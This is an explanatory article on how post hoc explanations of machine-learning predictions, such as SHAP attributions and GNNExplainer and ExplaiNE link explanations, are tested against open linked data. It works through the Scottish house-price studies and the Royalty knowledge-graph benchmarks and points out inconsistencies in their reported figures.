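# Testing post hoc explanations of machine-learning decisions against open linked data

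## What is a post hoc explanation, and what is linked data?

A post hoc explanation names the inputs or facts on which a machine-learning model's prediction supposedly rested. A separate procedure, called an explainer, produces it after the model has made the prediction. People want these explanations because the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks, are usually too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. But the explainer can also go wrong, and a wrong explanation may look as tidy as a right one.

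Researchers therefore look for something outside the explainer to check it against. One candidate is open linked data, which consists of facts that governments, libraries, scientists and volunteers publish on the web in a common format so that programs can read and combine them. Examples include some official statistics, DBpedia (a collection of facts drawn from Wikipedia), and several large collections of facts about drugs, genes and diseases. A tester can check how far an explanation agrees with the relationships recorded in the data.

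### Feature attribution and SHAP

Suppose a model estimates the average house price in a district from two figures, the share of detached houses and an index of illness. Its average prediction over all districts is £190,000, and for one district it predicts £270,000. A post hoc explanation might attribute £55,000 of the difference to the district's many detached houses and £25,000 to its low illness index. This kind of explanation is called a feature attribution, and it gives each input one number for a single prediction. The £55,000 is a share of the model's output, not an estimate of how prices would change if a developer built more detached houses. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard confusing attribution with causal effect as a major source of misreading in high-stakes uses.

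The numbers in this example come from an explainer called SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts from the average prediction and fixes the features at the district's own values, one at a time. Suppose that fixing the detached share first moves the expected prediction from 190 to 230 (in thousands), and fixing the illness index next moves it to 270. In the other order, the illness index moves it from 190 to 200, and the detached share moves it from 200 to 270. The detached share contributes 40 in one order and 70 in the other, so SHAP gives it the average, 55. The illness index gets the average of 40 and 10, which is 25.

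For any number of features, the contribution of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, *S* runs over the subsets of *F* that exclude *i*, and *v(S)* is the expected prediction with only the features in *S* fixed. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula gives additive attributions with three properties: the attributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs.

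For a linear model with independent features the sum collapses to something much simpler. If the prediction is $b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, then

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - E[x_j])$$

which is the feature's weight times its distance from its mean. Take a linear price model with an intercept of 200, a weight of 2 on the percentage of detached houses and a weight of −0.5 on the illness index. The district has 50% detached houses against a mean of 20%, so that feature contributes 2 × 30 = 60. Its illness index is 60 against a mean of 100, which contributes −0.5 × −40 = 20. Added to the mean prediction of 190, these give 270, as they should. (The formal statement in Lundberg and Lee prints the starting value as the intercept *b*, which would give 280 here. Their own diagram has it right: the starting value is the mean prediction.)

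To compute an expected prediction with the detached share fixed at 50%, one can average over the illness figures of all districts, or only those of districts where about half the houses are detached. Sarpong and Commey call the results the interventional and the conditional value, and note that they agree only when the features are independent. Districts with many detached houses probably have healthier residents, so the two values would differ here. With the conditional value, a feature the model doesn't use can still have a nonzero SHAP value because it is correlated with one the model does use. The term "SHAP values" can refer to results computed either way.

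### Explaining predictions about networks

Some models take a network as input, such as people joined by friendships or drugs joined to the diseases they treat. A common task is link prediction, which means estimating whether a link missing from the network should be there. The natural explanation for a predicted link is a few existing links. Two explainers that give such explanations come up repeatedly in tests against linked data.

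GNNExplainer, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, designed for graph neural networks, looks for a small part of the network that is enough to keep the prediction. A graph neural network makes a prediction about a node by passing numerical messages along the links around it, so that neighbourhood holds everything the prediction can depend on. Trying every subset of its links is out of the question, since the number of subsets grows exponentially. GNNExplainer instead attaches to each link an adjustable mask value between 0 and 1 and solves

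$$\min_M\; -\log P(\hat y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X)$$

where *A* is the table of links, *σ(M)* the mask, *X* the features of the nodes and *ŷ* the original prediction. In words, it adjusts the mask by gradient descent so that the prediction stays probable while the mask dims the links. A penalty on the total size of the mask favours small explanations, and another term pushes each value towards 0 or 1. GNNExplainer then discards the links with low values, and what remains is the explanation. A second mask does the same job for the node features. The mathematical argument for this shortcut assumes a convexity that neural networks lack, so the case for it is empirical: Ying and colleagues found that it often settles on good explanations anyway.

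*ExplaiNE* (Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie, 2019) explains links predicted by network embeddings, models that give each node a position in space and compute the probability of a link from the positions of its two ends. It calculates how fast the probability of the predicted link changes as an existing link weakens by an infinitesimal amount. The chain rule splits this derivative into how the best positions shift when the link weakens and how the probability responds to that shift. The explanation consists of the links whose weakening would lower the probability most. In a well-known network of 34 karate club members, for example, an embedding predicts a friendship between members 33 and 24. Some of member 33's existing friendships pull that member's position towards 24 and count in favour of the prediction, while others pull it away. Kang and colleagues chose the derivative over deleting each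 link and recomputing the embedding because recomputing is far too slow to repeat for many links, and because a single deletion can lead the optimisation to an entirely different arrangement of positions, which makes the change in probability erratic. To handle large networks, they consider only links that touch one end of the predicted link and hold every other node still.

GNNExplainer keeps the trained model fixed and changes its input, whereas ExplaiNE estimates how the trained embedding would have differed if a link had been slightly weaker. Because the two explainers measure different things, they could identify different links for the same prediction even if both worked correctly.

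### Triples, queries and ontologies

Linked data break information into triples, each a single fact in the form subject, relation, object. A set of triples forms a graph, because the object of one triple can be the subject of another; when the triples describe entities and the named relations between them, people usually speak of a knowledge graph. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026), an introduction to the web standard for writing triples, uses a small example along these lines:

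| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | is a friend of | Alice |
| Bob | is interested in | the Mona Lisa |
| the Mona Lisa | has as its creator | Leonardo da Vinci |
| the video *La Joconde à Washington* | has as its topic | the Mona Lisa |

In the machine-readable version, entities and relations have web identifiers in place of names. The painting's identifier comes from Wikidata, Leonardo's from DBpedia, and the video's from Europeana, a catalogue of European cultural heritage. Three of the four triples use the same identifier for the painting. A program can therefore join them, even if different organisations publish them, without anyone having to work out that "Mona Lisa" and "La Joconde" are the same picture. Berners-Lee (2006), the inventor of the web, set out this practice in four rules: name things with web identifiers, choose identifiers that people can look up, return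 useful information when someone looks one up, and include links to other things.

SPARQL is the query language for such graphs. A query is a pattern of triples with some places left open, for instance "someone is interested in a work, and that work has Leonardo da Vinci as its creator". On the graph above, this query returns Bob. Many public data sites have a SPARQL endpoint, an address where anyone can send queries.

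An ontology defines the classes and relations that a graph uses, and the rules that hold among them. For example, one rule might be that "is a friend of" always links a person to a person. Software can then derive from the first row of the table that Alice is a person, even though the table doesn't include that fact.

Official statistics need more structure, because a figure means nothing without its place and date. They are usually arranged in a data cube, where each cell holds one measured value and is identified by a set of dimensions, such as place and year. In an example from Karamanou, Brimos and colleagues (2024), *Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, the cube records the share of people at risk of poverty, and the cell for Greece in 2022 holds 29.1%. Their study predicts Scottish house prices from a government portal with 297 linked datasets. Such a portal can supply a district's illness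 rate and its house prices, but it contains no triple stating that illness lowers prices. The tester has to work out that relationship from the figures, whereas a medical knowledge graph may record directly that a drug treats a disease.

An ordinary table could hold any of these facts, but linked data offers a tester several advantages. A triple names a relation and gives it a direction, whereas a column headed "parent" can leave it unclear whether the person listed is the parent or the child. Shared identifiers let the tester add a second source when the first has too little information. Software can apply an ontology's rules and record which facts led to each conclusion, and that record can serve as the explanation a good explainer should find. Because the data are public, anyone can run the check again.

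### From producing explanations to testing them

At first, researchers used linked data to produce explanations. Paulheim (2012), in *Generating Possible Interpretations for Statistics from Linked Open Data*, presented a program that takes a statistic, such as a quality-of-living score for 218 cities or a corruption index for 178 countries, and looks up each place in DBpedia. The program generates tens of thousands of candidate features from this data, then searches for correlations and rules. Eighteen students and researchers rated the plausibility of 75 of the resulting hypotheses on a scale from 1 to 5. "Countries in Africa have a high corruption index" averaged 4.0. A hypothesis about countries with an international calling code above 221 averaged only 1.69, although those codes mostly belong to African countries. The calling code is a proxy, which means it predicts the outcome only because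 it is correlated with something else. Participants found the hypotheses as a whole surprising and non-trivial, but did not find them trustworthy.

Dedalo, a program by Tiddi, d'Aquin and Motta (2014), explains why a set of items belongs together. It follows chains of triples outward from the items until it reaches something that items in the group share more often than items outside it. Given library books that music technology students had borrowed, it first found that the books were about sound recording. It then followed links from the British Library's data to the Library of Congress's and found that the books' topics fell under physical science. The second explanation scored higher on the program's measure of fit (0.5% against 0.2%), though many readers would prefer the first. Dedalo could not explain why students from certain English regions favoured certain faculties. Data that might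 have explained this existed on the web, but no links joined the relevant datasets.

The two programs explained a statistic and a grouping rather than a model's prediction, so their explanations could be judged only by whether they seemed true and sensible. Later work used the same resources to explain models. For instance, *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries* runs a classifier on items that a knowledge graph describes, and looks for a query that returns the items the classifier put in a given class.

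Testing also began only years after Paulheim's program and Dedalo. Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue (2021) set out to compare GNNExplainer with ExplaiNE, but found no standard dataset or score for explanations of links predicted in a knowledge graph. In *A Simplified Benchmark for Non-ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*, they made their own by applying rules to triples about royal families, so that each derived fact came with the facts that justified it.

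### Two meanings of "ground truth"

A test of this kind involves the model, the explanation, and the world as recorded in the data. Comparing the explanation with the data measures how well they agree. Comparing it with the model measures its faithfulness, which is the extent to which it identifies what the model relied on, whether or not that is true of the world. Comparing the model with the data shows whether the model learned the recorded relationship, but does not test the explainer.

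Confusingly, researchers use "ground truth" for the standard in both of the first two comparisons. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate the two meanings. One is the set of features responsible for the outcome in the process that generated the data. The other is the set of features that influenced the model's prediction, even if the model learned a spurious correlation.

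If a model predicts corruption from calling codes alone and an explainer reports exactly this, the explanation is perfect by the second standard. But a tester may instead compare it with a reference explanation, the expected answer supplied by the data, a rule or a curator. If that reference is poverty, the explanation fails, and an explainer that wrongly reported poverty would pass.

The second kind of ground truth is much harder to get. The direct method is to remove a feature and measure how much the prediction changes. In real data, though, this usually means replacing the feature's value with another, which may produce an input unlike any the model was trained on. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore use artificial data, from which they can remove a component cleanly. Looking up a fact in a public knowledge graph is far easier, which is a large part of linked data's appeal as a reference.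 But the fact describes the world, and whether a match with it reveals anything about the model is disputed.

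## What have official statistics published as linked data shown about feature attributions?

Testing feature attributions with official statistics involves training a model on the figures, explaining its predictions, and checking whether the explanations are sound. A group at the University of Macedonia in Thessaloniki has done this with house prices in small areas of Scotland. Kalampokis, Karamanou and Tarabanis (2021), in *Applying Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques on Linked Open Government Data*, explored whether the approach was feasible. Karamanou, Kalampokis and Tarabanis (2022), in *Linked Open Government Data to Predict and Explain House Prices*, developed it further with the same kind of model and the same explainer, SHAP. In 2024 Karamanou and colleagues switched to a graph neural network, explained it by other means, and compared the results with the earlier ones.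 That comparison is the group's main evidence about the attributions themselves.

### Building the dataset

The Scottish portal, statistics.gov.scot, stored its figures as data cubes, with dimensions such as place, period and age group. In the linked-data version, every cell is an "observation" with its own web identifier. The portal's guide, *Querying data with SPARQL*, shows an observation that records the percentage of children in one area with no obvious tooth decay. One triple links the observation to its dataset, and others give the place, the period and the value.

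The datasets identify places by a shared list of codes. Hazlehead-06, for instance, is one of Aberdeen's data zones, the small neighbourhoods used in Scottish statistics. Its code is S01006552 in every dataset that covers it, so a single SPARQL query can fetch its illness figure from one dataset and its housing figures from another. Scotland has 6,976 data zones on the 2011 boundaries, most with between 500 and 1,000 residents.

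Karamanou and colleagues first searched for datasets that shared a year and a level of geography and that recorded ratios, percentages or scores, and found 30. They ran a second query repeatedly, for different years, to see which year had the most datasets, and chose 2015. A third query, limited to data zones and to periods that included 2015, left 16 datasets. They then set the remaining dimensions by hand, which allowed one dataset to yield several indicators, for a total of 60. The list includes the share of children aged 0–15 in low-income families and the share aged 0–19, presumably from one dataset with its age dimension set to two values. One of the 60 indicators is the mean house price, and the other 59 are the model's features.

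This procedure selects features because the portal holds them, whether or not they affect house prices. Of the 59 features, 21 are about fires. They cover seven kinds of fire, each with figures for all fires, accidental fires and non-accidental fires. None of the 59 gives the size or age of the houses. An attribution can only divide a prediction among the features the model has, so it may credit the share of detached houses with an effect of house size.

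Anyone who wants to repeat the work can still get the data. Karamanou, Kalampokis and Tarabanis published their queries on GitHub in *scottish_statistics_losd* and the resulting table as *Integrated Statistical Indicators from Scottish Linked Open Government Data* (2022). But Stallibrass (2026) announced in *data.gov.scot* that the Scottish Government would replace the statistics.gov.scot portal in August 2026 and close the old one on 31 October, and pointed publishers who used its SPARQL endpoint to documentation for a different interface, CKAN. According to the new portal's page *What has changed from statistics.gov.scot*, the old datasets are available there and programs can still access data, but the page doesn't mention SPARQL. A researcher who wanted another year or other indicators would probably have to rewrite the queries.

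The published counts are also inconsistent. Karamanou and colleagues report extracting 6,976 data zones, removing 782 that had no values for any feature, and keeping 6,014. Removing 782 would leave 6,194, so 180 zones are unaccounted for. The final figure is probably right, because it is 86.2% of 6,976, which matches the coverage they give. They also mention leaving out zones that lacked one or more values, which might explain the other 180. Either way, about one zone in seven is absent, and they don't compare the missing zones with the rest.

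### The SHAP explanation

The task is to predict whether the mean house price in a data zone is above £163,478, the average over all zones. Prices range from £20,604 in part of Cumbernauld to £1,244,910 in part of Leith, Edinburgh. Only 39% of zones are above the average, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right for 61% of zones.

The 2021 and 2022 studies used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. The 2022 model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.923. This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen above-average zone higher than a randomly chosen below-average one, and guessing would score 0.5. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.891, compared with about 0.39 for guessing, so the model had clearly learned something about where houses are expensive.

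According to SHAP, the comparative illness factor had the most effect on the model's decisions. This factor measures sickness indirectly, as the number of people who receive disability benefits divided by the number expected from the area's mix of ages and sexes. A value of 100 means the number is as expected. In Aberdeen, City Centre West 01 has a value of 55, and the neighbouring City Centre East 04 has 95. Who lives in an area depends partly on who can afford its houses, so even a perfectly faithful attribution to this feature would not show whether illness lowers prices or low prices bring in people who are ill and poor.

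Feature importance also varied a good deal by area. Karamanou and colleagues found that in some data zones the model's decision depended mostly on features that ranked lower overall, such as the percentage of detached houses or of employment-deprived residents.

### Adding the neighbours

XGBoost treats each data zone independently, although a prosperous area may well raise prices in neighbouring zones. For the 2024 study, Karamanou and colleagues therefore linked each zone to the zones it borders, which gave a network of 6,014 zones and 20,521 links, or just under seven neighbours per zone.

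GraphSAGE was the most accurate of the three graph neural networks tested. It updates each zone's numerical description by combining it with the average description of a sample of its neighbours. It does this twice, so a prediction can draw on neighbours of neighbours. Its mean accuracy over 30 training runs was 0.876, reported as 3.6% better than XGBoost. The areas under the ROC curve were closer, at 0.93 for GraphSAGE, 0.92 for XGBoost and 0.90 for an ordinary neural network without the links. Including information about neighbouring zones seems to improve predictions slightly.

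These scores may also overstate the accuracy of all the models. The group put 60% of the zones in the training set, 20% in a validation set and 20% in the test set, and the article doesn't mention any attempt to keep neighbouring zones in the same set. If the assignment was random, a test zone with seven neighbours had less than a 0.2% chance (0.4⁷) of having none of them in the training set. Neighbouring zones often have similar houses, residents and prices, so a flexible model can score well by identifying which part of town a zone is in, without learning a relationship that holds elsewhere. Holding out whole council areas would show how accurate the models are in areas they weren't trained on, and whether the same features still rank highest.

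For an overall explanation of GraphSAGE, the group trained a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. The surrogate was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability *p*:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{59}\beta_j x_j$$

Each feature $x_j$ was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the size of its coefficient $\beta_j$ was used as the measure of its importance. The comparative illness factor had the largest negative coefficient and detached dwellings the largest positive one. Terraced dwellings, mothers who smoke and households with a single-adult tax discount also had negative coefficients, which indicate lower prices. Mothers who had never smoked, school attendance, occupied households and flats had positive coefficients, which indicate higher prices. Travel times mostly had small negative coefficients. Vehicle fires and accidental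 outdoor fires had small positive coefficients, while accidental refuse fires had negative ones.

A surrogate model is informative only to the extent that it reproduces the original model's predictions. The article reports the regression's coefficients but not how often the regression and GraphSAGE gave the same answer, so a reader can't tell how much of GraphSAGE's behaviour the coefficients describe. That figure is particularly important here because the regression uses only a zone's own features, whereas GraphSAGE also uses its neighbours'. The regression must give the same prediction for two zones with identical features, even if their surroundings are very different and GraphSAGE can give them different predictions.

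Even a high score wouldn't show that the surrogate explains the network. GraphSAGE's predictions match the true answers about seven times in eight, so a regression trained on the true answers would probably have similar coefficients. Fitting that second regression would be an easy control. If it gave the same ranking, the surrogate would have revealed little about the network beyond what was already in the raw statistics.

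### Two neighbourhoods in Aberdeen

To explain individual predictions, the group used GNNExplainer, which looks for the links and features that are enough to preserve a prediction. They applied it to two adjacent zones they had already examined with SHAP, Hazlehead-06 (mean price £257,621) and Summerhill-01 (£251,658). GraphSAGE had correctly classified both as above the national average.

For Summerhill-01, the most important feature was the urban–rural classification, followed by the illness factor, employment deprivation, the attainment of school leavers and detached dwellings. For Hazlehead-06, the illness factor and dwelling fires scored highly, and flats, occupied households and mothers who used to smoke also featured. The two areas share a boundary and differ in price by about £6,000, yet their explanations were noticeably different. Karamanou and colleagues conclude that policymakers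 should look at local factors as well as national ones. That may be good advice, but it assumes that the difference comes from the neighbourhoods. It could also come from the explainer, GNNExplainer, which can produce different masks from different starting points. Running it several times on each zone would show whether the lists differ more between the two zones than between runs on the same zone.

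The article's reading of the Summerhill-01 network contains an error that matters more than the missing 180 zones. It names six zones that had little influence on the prediction and describes all six as having below-average prices, which would suggest that the model ignores poor neighbours. But one of the six, S01006552, is Hazlehead-06, whose price is well above average. Hazlehead-06 also borders Summerhill-01, and the article describes all of the immediate neighbours as highly influential. The code may be a misprint, but the portal's own price data were enough to expose the inconsistency. This is a modest example of how linked data can be used to catch a false statement about the world in the account that people give of an explanation.

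### What agreement between explainers is worth

The comparative illness factor and detached dwellings rank highest overall in both the SHAP and surrogate results. Karamanou and colleagues take this as a sign that the two features are robust across different machine-learning models. This seems right for the Scottish data. The agreement is more impressive because the two rankings measure importance differently and needn't match even for the same model.

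Suppose a logistic regression has a coefficient of 4 on refuse fires and 2 on detached dwellings, both on a 0–1 scale. Ranking by coefficient puts refuse fires first. But suppose a few extreme zones stretch the fire scale, so that nearly every zone has a value below 0.05. Fires then shift the log-odds of a typical zone by less than 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. If the share of detached dwellings is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average distance from the mean is 0.25, so it shifts the log-odds by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 on average. Ranking features by the average size of their SHAP values, the usual practice, would put detached dwellings first.

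However, this agreement is very weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. The two models learned from the same table, so any strong pattern in it is likely to appear in both explanations, whether or not each explainer correctly describes its own model. Both explanations can also contain the same error, such as crediting the illness factor with an effect that comes from employment deprivation, which tends to be high in the same places. If the explainers had disagreed, both could still have been correct, because the models might have relied on different features.

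In the local results, GNNExplainer and SHAP gave different leading features for the Aberdeen zones. The group attributes the difference to the network's use of neighbours, which could be the reason, but they changed the model and the explainer at the same time, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. SHAP can also be applied to GraphSAGE, which would keep the model fixed.

Even then, the numbers would need careful handling, because the two methods measure different things. A SHAP value is signed and, in the XGBoost study, refers to the zone's own features, whereas GNNExplainer mask values are unsigned and the group summed them over every zone in the explanation. A high score for employment deprivation in Summerhill-01 could therefore mean that the model used the figures for surrounding zones, and the score doesn't show whether those figures raised or lowered the prediction.

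Retraining a model with and without some features gives a different kind of evidence. In *The Impacts of Open Data and eXplainable AI*, Trindade Neves, Aparicio and de Castro Neto (2024) started with an XGBoost model that used a private dataset to predict prices of properties for sale in Lisbon, with an average error of €51,734. Adding open-data features cut the error by 8.24%, to about €47,500. According to SHAP, bank valuations, culture and distance to the subway had the largest effects among the added features.

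The smaller error shows, without relying on an explainer, that the open data contained useful information about prices. It doesn't show that SHAP divided the credit correctly among the new features. Bank valuations are also a rather easy case, since a bank's estimate of home values should obviously help predict prices. A similar experiment in the Scottish study would be to retrain the model without the illness factor. If accuracy hardly fell, the other 58 features could largely replace that factor, though the original model might still have relied on it heavily.

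### Fixing the expected signs in advance

None of these comparisons has a reference explanation, but housing economics could supply at least a rough one. Economists have long used hedonic regression, which treats a house as a bundle of attributes and estimates what buyers pay for each. Critics object partly because the method usually assumes linear relationships, but using it only to judge whether an attribute should raise or lower prices requires a much weaker claim than estimating by how much.

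In a stricter check, the tester would write down the expected signs and a reason for each before running the explainer, then count the matches. The table lists some plausible expectations beside the signs that Karamanou and colleagues reported for their surrogate. It only illustrates the format, because the results were already known.

| Feature | Expected sign | Reason | Sign in the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
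| Detached dwellings | positive | larger homes with more land | positive |
| Comparative illness factor | negative | residents tend to have less money | negative |
| School attendance | positive | parents pay to live near good schools | positive |
| Travel times to services | negative | buyers value convenience | mostly negative, small |
| Flats | negative | smaller homes | positive |
| Vehicle fires | negative | a sign of disorder | positive, small |

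Flats and vehicle fires have positive signs where negative ones would be expected. Flats are common in the middle of Edinburgh, where homes are expensive, and perhaps cars burn more often where people own more of them. These explanations may be true, but nobody would have needed them if the signs had been negative, so a reader who sees the results first can find almost any list of attributions sensible. The article's own comments are somewhat like this. It suggests that the positive coefficients for school attendance and for mothers who never smoked could reflect education and healthier living, but later concedes that the smoking figures don't seem intuitively relevant to house prices. It recommends that future studies justify each indicator by its theoretical relevance to the housing market as well as its statistical significance. Writing down each indicator's expected sign before seeing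 the results would be a small further step.

The expected sign of a coefficient has to be chosen carefully if the data are to confirm or refute it. The portal divides dwellings into detached, semi-detached, terraced, flats and unknown, and these five shares should add up to 100%. In a logistic regression on the raw shares, adding 1 to all five coefficients and subtracting 1 from the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged, but it turns a coefficient of −0.5 on flats into +0.5. Only the differences between the five coefficients have a definite meaning, so a better expectation would be an order, with detached above terraced and terraced above flats. The surrogate has detached dwellings above terraced ones, as expected, but it also has flats above terraced dwellings. The choice of intercept can't explain this disagreement. The most likely explanation is location, since the features include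 no city names and the share of flats may be acting as a proxy for Edinburgh.

Ranks are harder to predict than signs because they depend on how the explainer measures importance and on how many near-duplicates a feature has. The attribution for whatever fires indicate may be split so widely among the 21 fire features that each ranks low. A tester could sum the attributions within groups (fires, dwelling types, smoking) before ranking the groups, and make a coarse prediction, such as that dwelling types will rank in the top three. The tester would also have to choose the groups in advance and calculate how often a random ranking would pass.

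The expectations should come from data other than the model's. *Explainable housing price prediction with determinant analysis* (2022) describes a similar-looking procedure, in which a regression first identifies the significant determinants of house prices and SHAP then examines which features cause the major changes. But if both steps use the same figures, their results would probably agree anyway. Hedonic studies of English or Irish towns would be a more independent source of expectations for Scotland.

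The 2015 Scottish table is no longer much use for a first test, because anyone can now see which features had positive attributions. A later year would be little better, because a neighbourhood's housing and relative prosperity change slowly. A more convincing test would use what economists already know to predict the sign of each feature's attribution, publish those predictions, and only then train and explain a model for a country whose results nobody has seen.

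## How can rules applied to linked facts supply an expected explanation?

A tester has to guess what a good explanation would contain for house prices, but family relationships are easier because some follow from others by definition. If a woman's father is Louis XIV and his mother is Anne of Austria, then Anne is the woman's grandmother, and those two facts explain why. Halliwell and colleagues built their Royalty datasets on rules like this one, then trained a neural network to predict the derived facts and checked whether explainers identified the facts they were derived from. Halliwell (2022) explains in *Evaluating Explanations of Relational Graph Convolutional Network Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs* that they chose families because these require no specialist knowledge.

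### Recording which facts trigger a rule

Each rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion. The rule for grandparents is

$$\text{hasGrandparent}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{hasParent}(X,P) \land \text{hasParent}(P,Y)$$

Y is a grandparent of X if X has a parent P and P has a parent Y. A semantic reasoner, a program that applies such rules, searches the graph for triples that satisfy the conditions. In Halliwell and colleagues' example, it finds the triples "Princess Marie Anne has parent Louis XIV" and "Louis XIV has parent Anne of Austria". It then adds "Princess Marie Anne has grandparent Anne of Austria" to the graph and stores the two parent triples as the explanation for the new triple. The reasoner does this for every match of every rule, so once someone has written the rules, nobody has to label explanations by hand.

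The other three rules have a single condition each:

| Derived fact | Expected explanation |
|---|---|
| X has spouse Y | Y has spouse X |
| X has successor Y | Y has predecessor X |
| X has predecessor Y | Y has successor X |
| X has grandparent Y | X has parent P, and P has parent Y |

Royalty-20k covers spouses, successors and predecessors. The reasoner generated 7,924 of its 20,080 triples. Royalty-30k covers spouses, parents and grandparents, and the reasoner generated 11,499 of its 30,734 triples, including all 7,736 about grandparents.

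Halliwell and colleagues wanted each fact to have exactly one correct explanation, so that an explainer would never have to choose arbitrarily between two good ones. But a king's predecessor is often also his parent, so a parent triple could reasonably explain a succession. Royalty-20k has no parent triples and Royalty-30k has no successions, so this ambiguity can't arise in either dataset.

Even so, the explanations are unique only relative to the chosen rules. Suppose the graph also contains the facts that Marie Anne's brother has Louis XIV as a parent and Anne of Austria as a grandparent. A network could reasonably infer from these that Anne is probably Marie Anne's grandmother too, but an explainer that returned the brother's triples would score lower for including them.

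### The network and the explainers

The model is a relational graph convolutional network, a graph neural network with different weights for different relations, so that a parent can affect the vector of numbers representing a person differently from a spouse. To score a possible triple with subject *s*, relation *r* and object *o*, it multiplies the two people's vectors and a vector for the relation, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results:

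$$f(s,r,o) = \sum_k e_{s,k}\, w_{r,k}\, e_{o,k}$$

A higher score means the triple is more likely to be a fact. The network's accuracy ranged from 0.70 on all of Royalty-30k to 0.80 on spouses.

Halliwell and colleagues then asked GNNExplainer and ExplaiNE to explain the predictions by choosing triples from the graph. Neither explainer had been tested this way before. Gandon, Halliwell and Lecue point out in *Evaluation d’explications pour la prédiction de liens dans les graphes de connaissances* that ExplaiNE's original evaluation measured how far the genres of a recommended film overlapped with those of the top five explanations. This check works for films but doesn't carry over easily to other graphs. GNNExplainer had not been evaluated on this task. More generally, *RAW-Explainer* (2025) notes that most explainers for graph neural networks were made for graphs with only one kind of link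 and don't take account of relation types, such as parent and spouse, which carry most of the information in a family graph.

### Measuring the overlap

Let *T* be the set of expected facts and *R* the set that the explainer returns. The usual measures of overlap are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|R \cap T|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap T|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|R \cap T|}{|R \cup T|}$$

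Precision is the share of returned facts that are correct, and recall is the share of expected facts that the explainer found. Jaccard similarity is the number of facts in both the returned and expected sets, divided by the number of distinct facts across the two sets. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

Suppose an explainer returns 20 facts for a grandparent prediction, including the two correct ones. Its recall is 2/2 = 1, but its precision is 2/20 = 0.1, and its F1 is 0.18. Its Jaccard similarity is also 2/20 = 0.1, because the union of the returned and correct facts contains only those 20. If the explainer instead returned a single correct fact, its recall would fall to 0.5, but its precision would rise to 1 and its Jaccard similarity to 0.5, five times the score for returning both correct facts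 with 18 irrelevant ones.

Recall is a version of completeness, which Balbi, Bindt and colleagues describe in *A Semantic Framework for Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations in Link Prediction* as how much of the actual reason an explanation covers. They point out that measuring completeness requires a ground truth. In the Royalty datasets, the ground truth is the rule's reason for the fact, which may not be the network's reason for the prediction.

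### Results on the Royalty datasets

The table gives the scores by relation. The scores for spouses are identical in the two datasets.

| Relation | Explainer | Precision | Recall | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | GNNExplainer | 0.656 | 1.0 | 0.328 |
| Spouse | ExplaiNE | 0.754 | 0.571 | 0.388 |
| Successor | GNNExplainer | 0.182 | 1.0 | 0.178 |
| Successor | ExplaiNE | 0.319 | 0.317 | 0.314 |
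| Predecessor | GNNExplainer | 0.182 | 1.0 | 0.178 |
| Predecessor | ExplaiNE | 0.368 | 0.365 | 0.363 |
| Grandparent | GNNExplainer | 0.067 | 1.0 | 0.133 |
| Grandparent | ExplaiNE | 0.101 | 0.135 | 0.135 |

GNNExplainer always found the expected facts, but it also included others, up to 20 triples per explanation on average. ExplaiNE was more selective, but it often returned the wrong facts. To explain why Albert III, Count of Everstein, has the spouse Richeza of Poland, it should have returned the same marriage in the other direction. Instead, it returned Richeza's marriage to a king of León and Castile.

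GNNExplainer's perfect recall is less impressive than it looks. Halliwell and colleagues note that an explainer could achieve perfect recall by returning the whole graph, which GNNExplainer didn't do. But a network of this kind can only use links within a few steps of the two people. If there were only about 20 such links, a 20-triple explanation would include them all. The article doesn't report how many such links each pair had, which would show how much GNNExplainer had ruled out.

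Some of the scores are also inconsistent with the usual definitions. When recall is 1 in every case, the union of the two sets is the returned set, so precision and Jaccard similarity should be equal. For GNNExplainer they are nearly equal on successors and predecessors, but precision is twice the Jaccard score on spouses and half of it on grandparents. ExplaiNE's Jaccard score on grandparents is 0.135 and its precision is 0.101, but Jaccard similarity can't exceed precision, because the union is at least as large as the returned set.

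The article includes no formulas or description of how the cases were averaged, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. Since the ratios are almost exactly two, the cause may be a difference in counting. For example, counting a matched pair of parent facts as one hit would halve the precision on grandparents. The reported size of the explanations also suggests that the Jaccard score is more reliable for grandparents. Two correct facts among an average of 20 would give a precision of at least 0.1, which is more than 0.067 but compatible with 0.133. A precision of 0.133 would mean GNNExplainer typically returned about 15 facts to explain a grandparent, two of them correct.

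The two measures also rank the explainers differently. ExplaiNE has the higher Jaccard score on every relation, though only just on grandparents, while GNNExplainer has the higher F1 on spouses (0.792 against 0.65) and grandparents (0.125 against 0.115). Halliwell and colleagues conclude that F1 is not appropriate for the task because it rewards GNNExplainer's high recall. That can't fully explain the difference, because the Jaccard similarity for a single explanation equals F1/(2 − F1), so both measures always put two explanations in the same order. The difference must come from how the cases were combined or counted. The reported F1 scores match those produced by averaging precision and recall over all cases and then combining the averages, which can hide how poor the typical explanation is.

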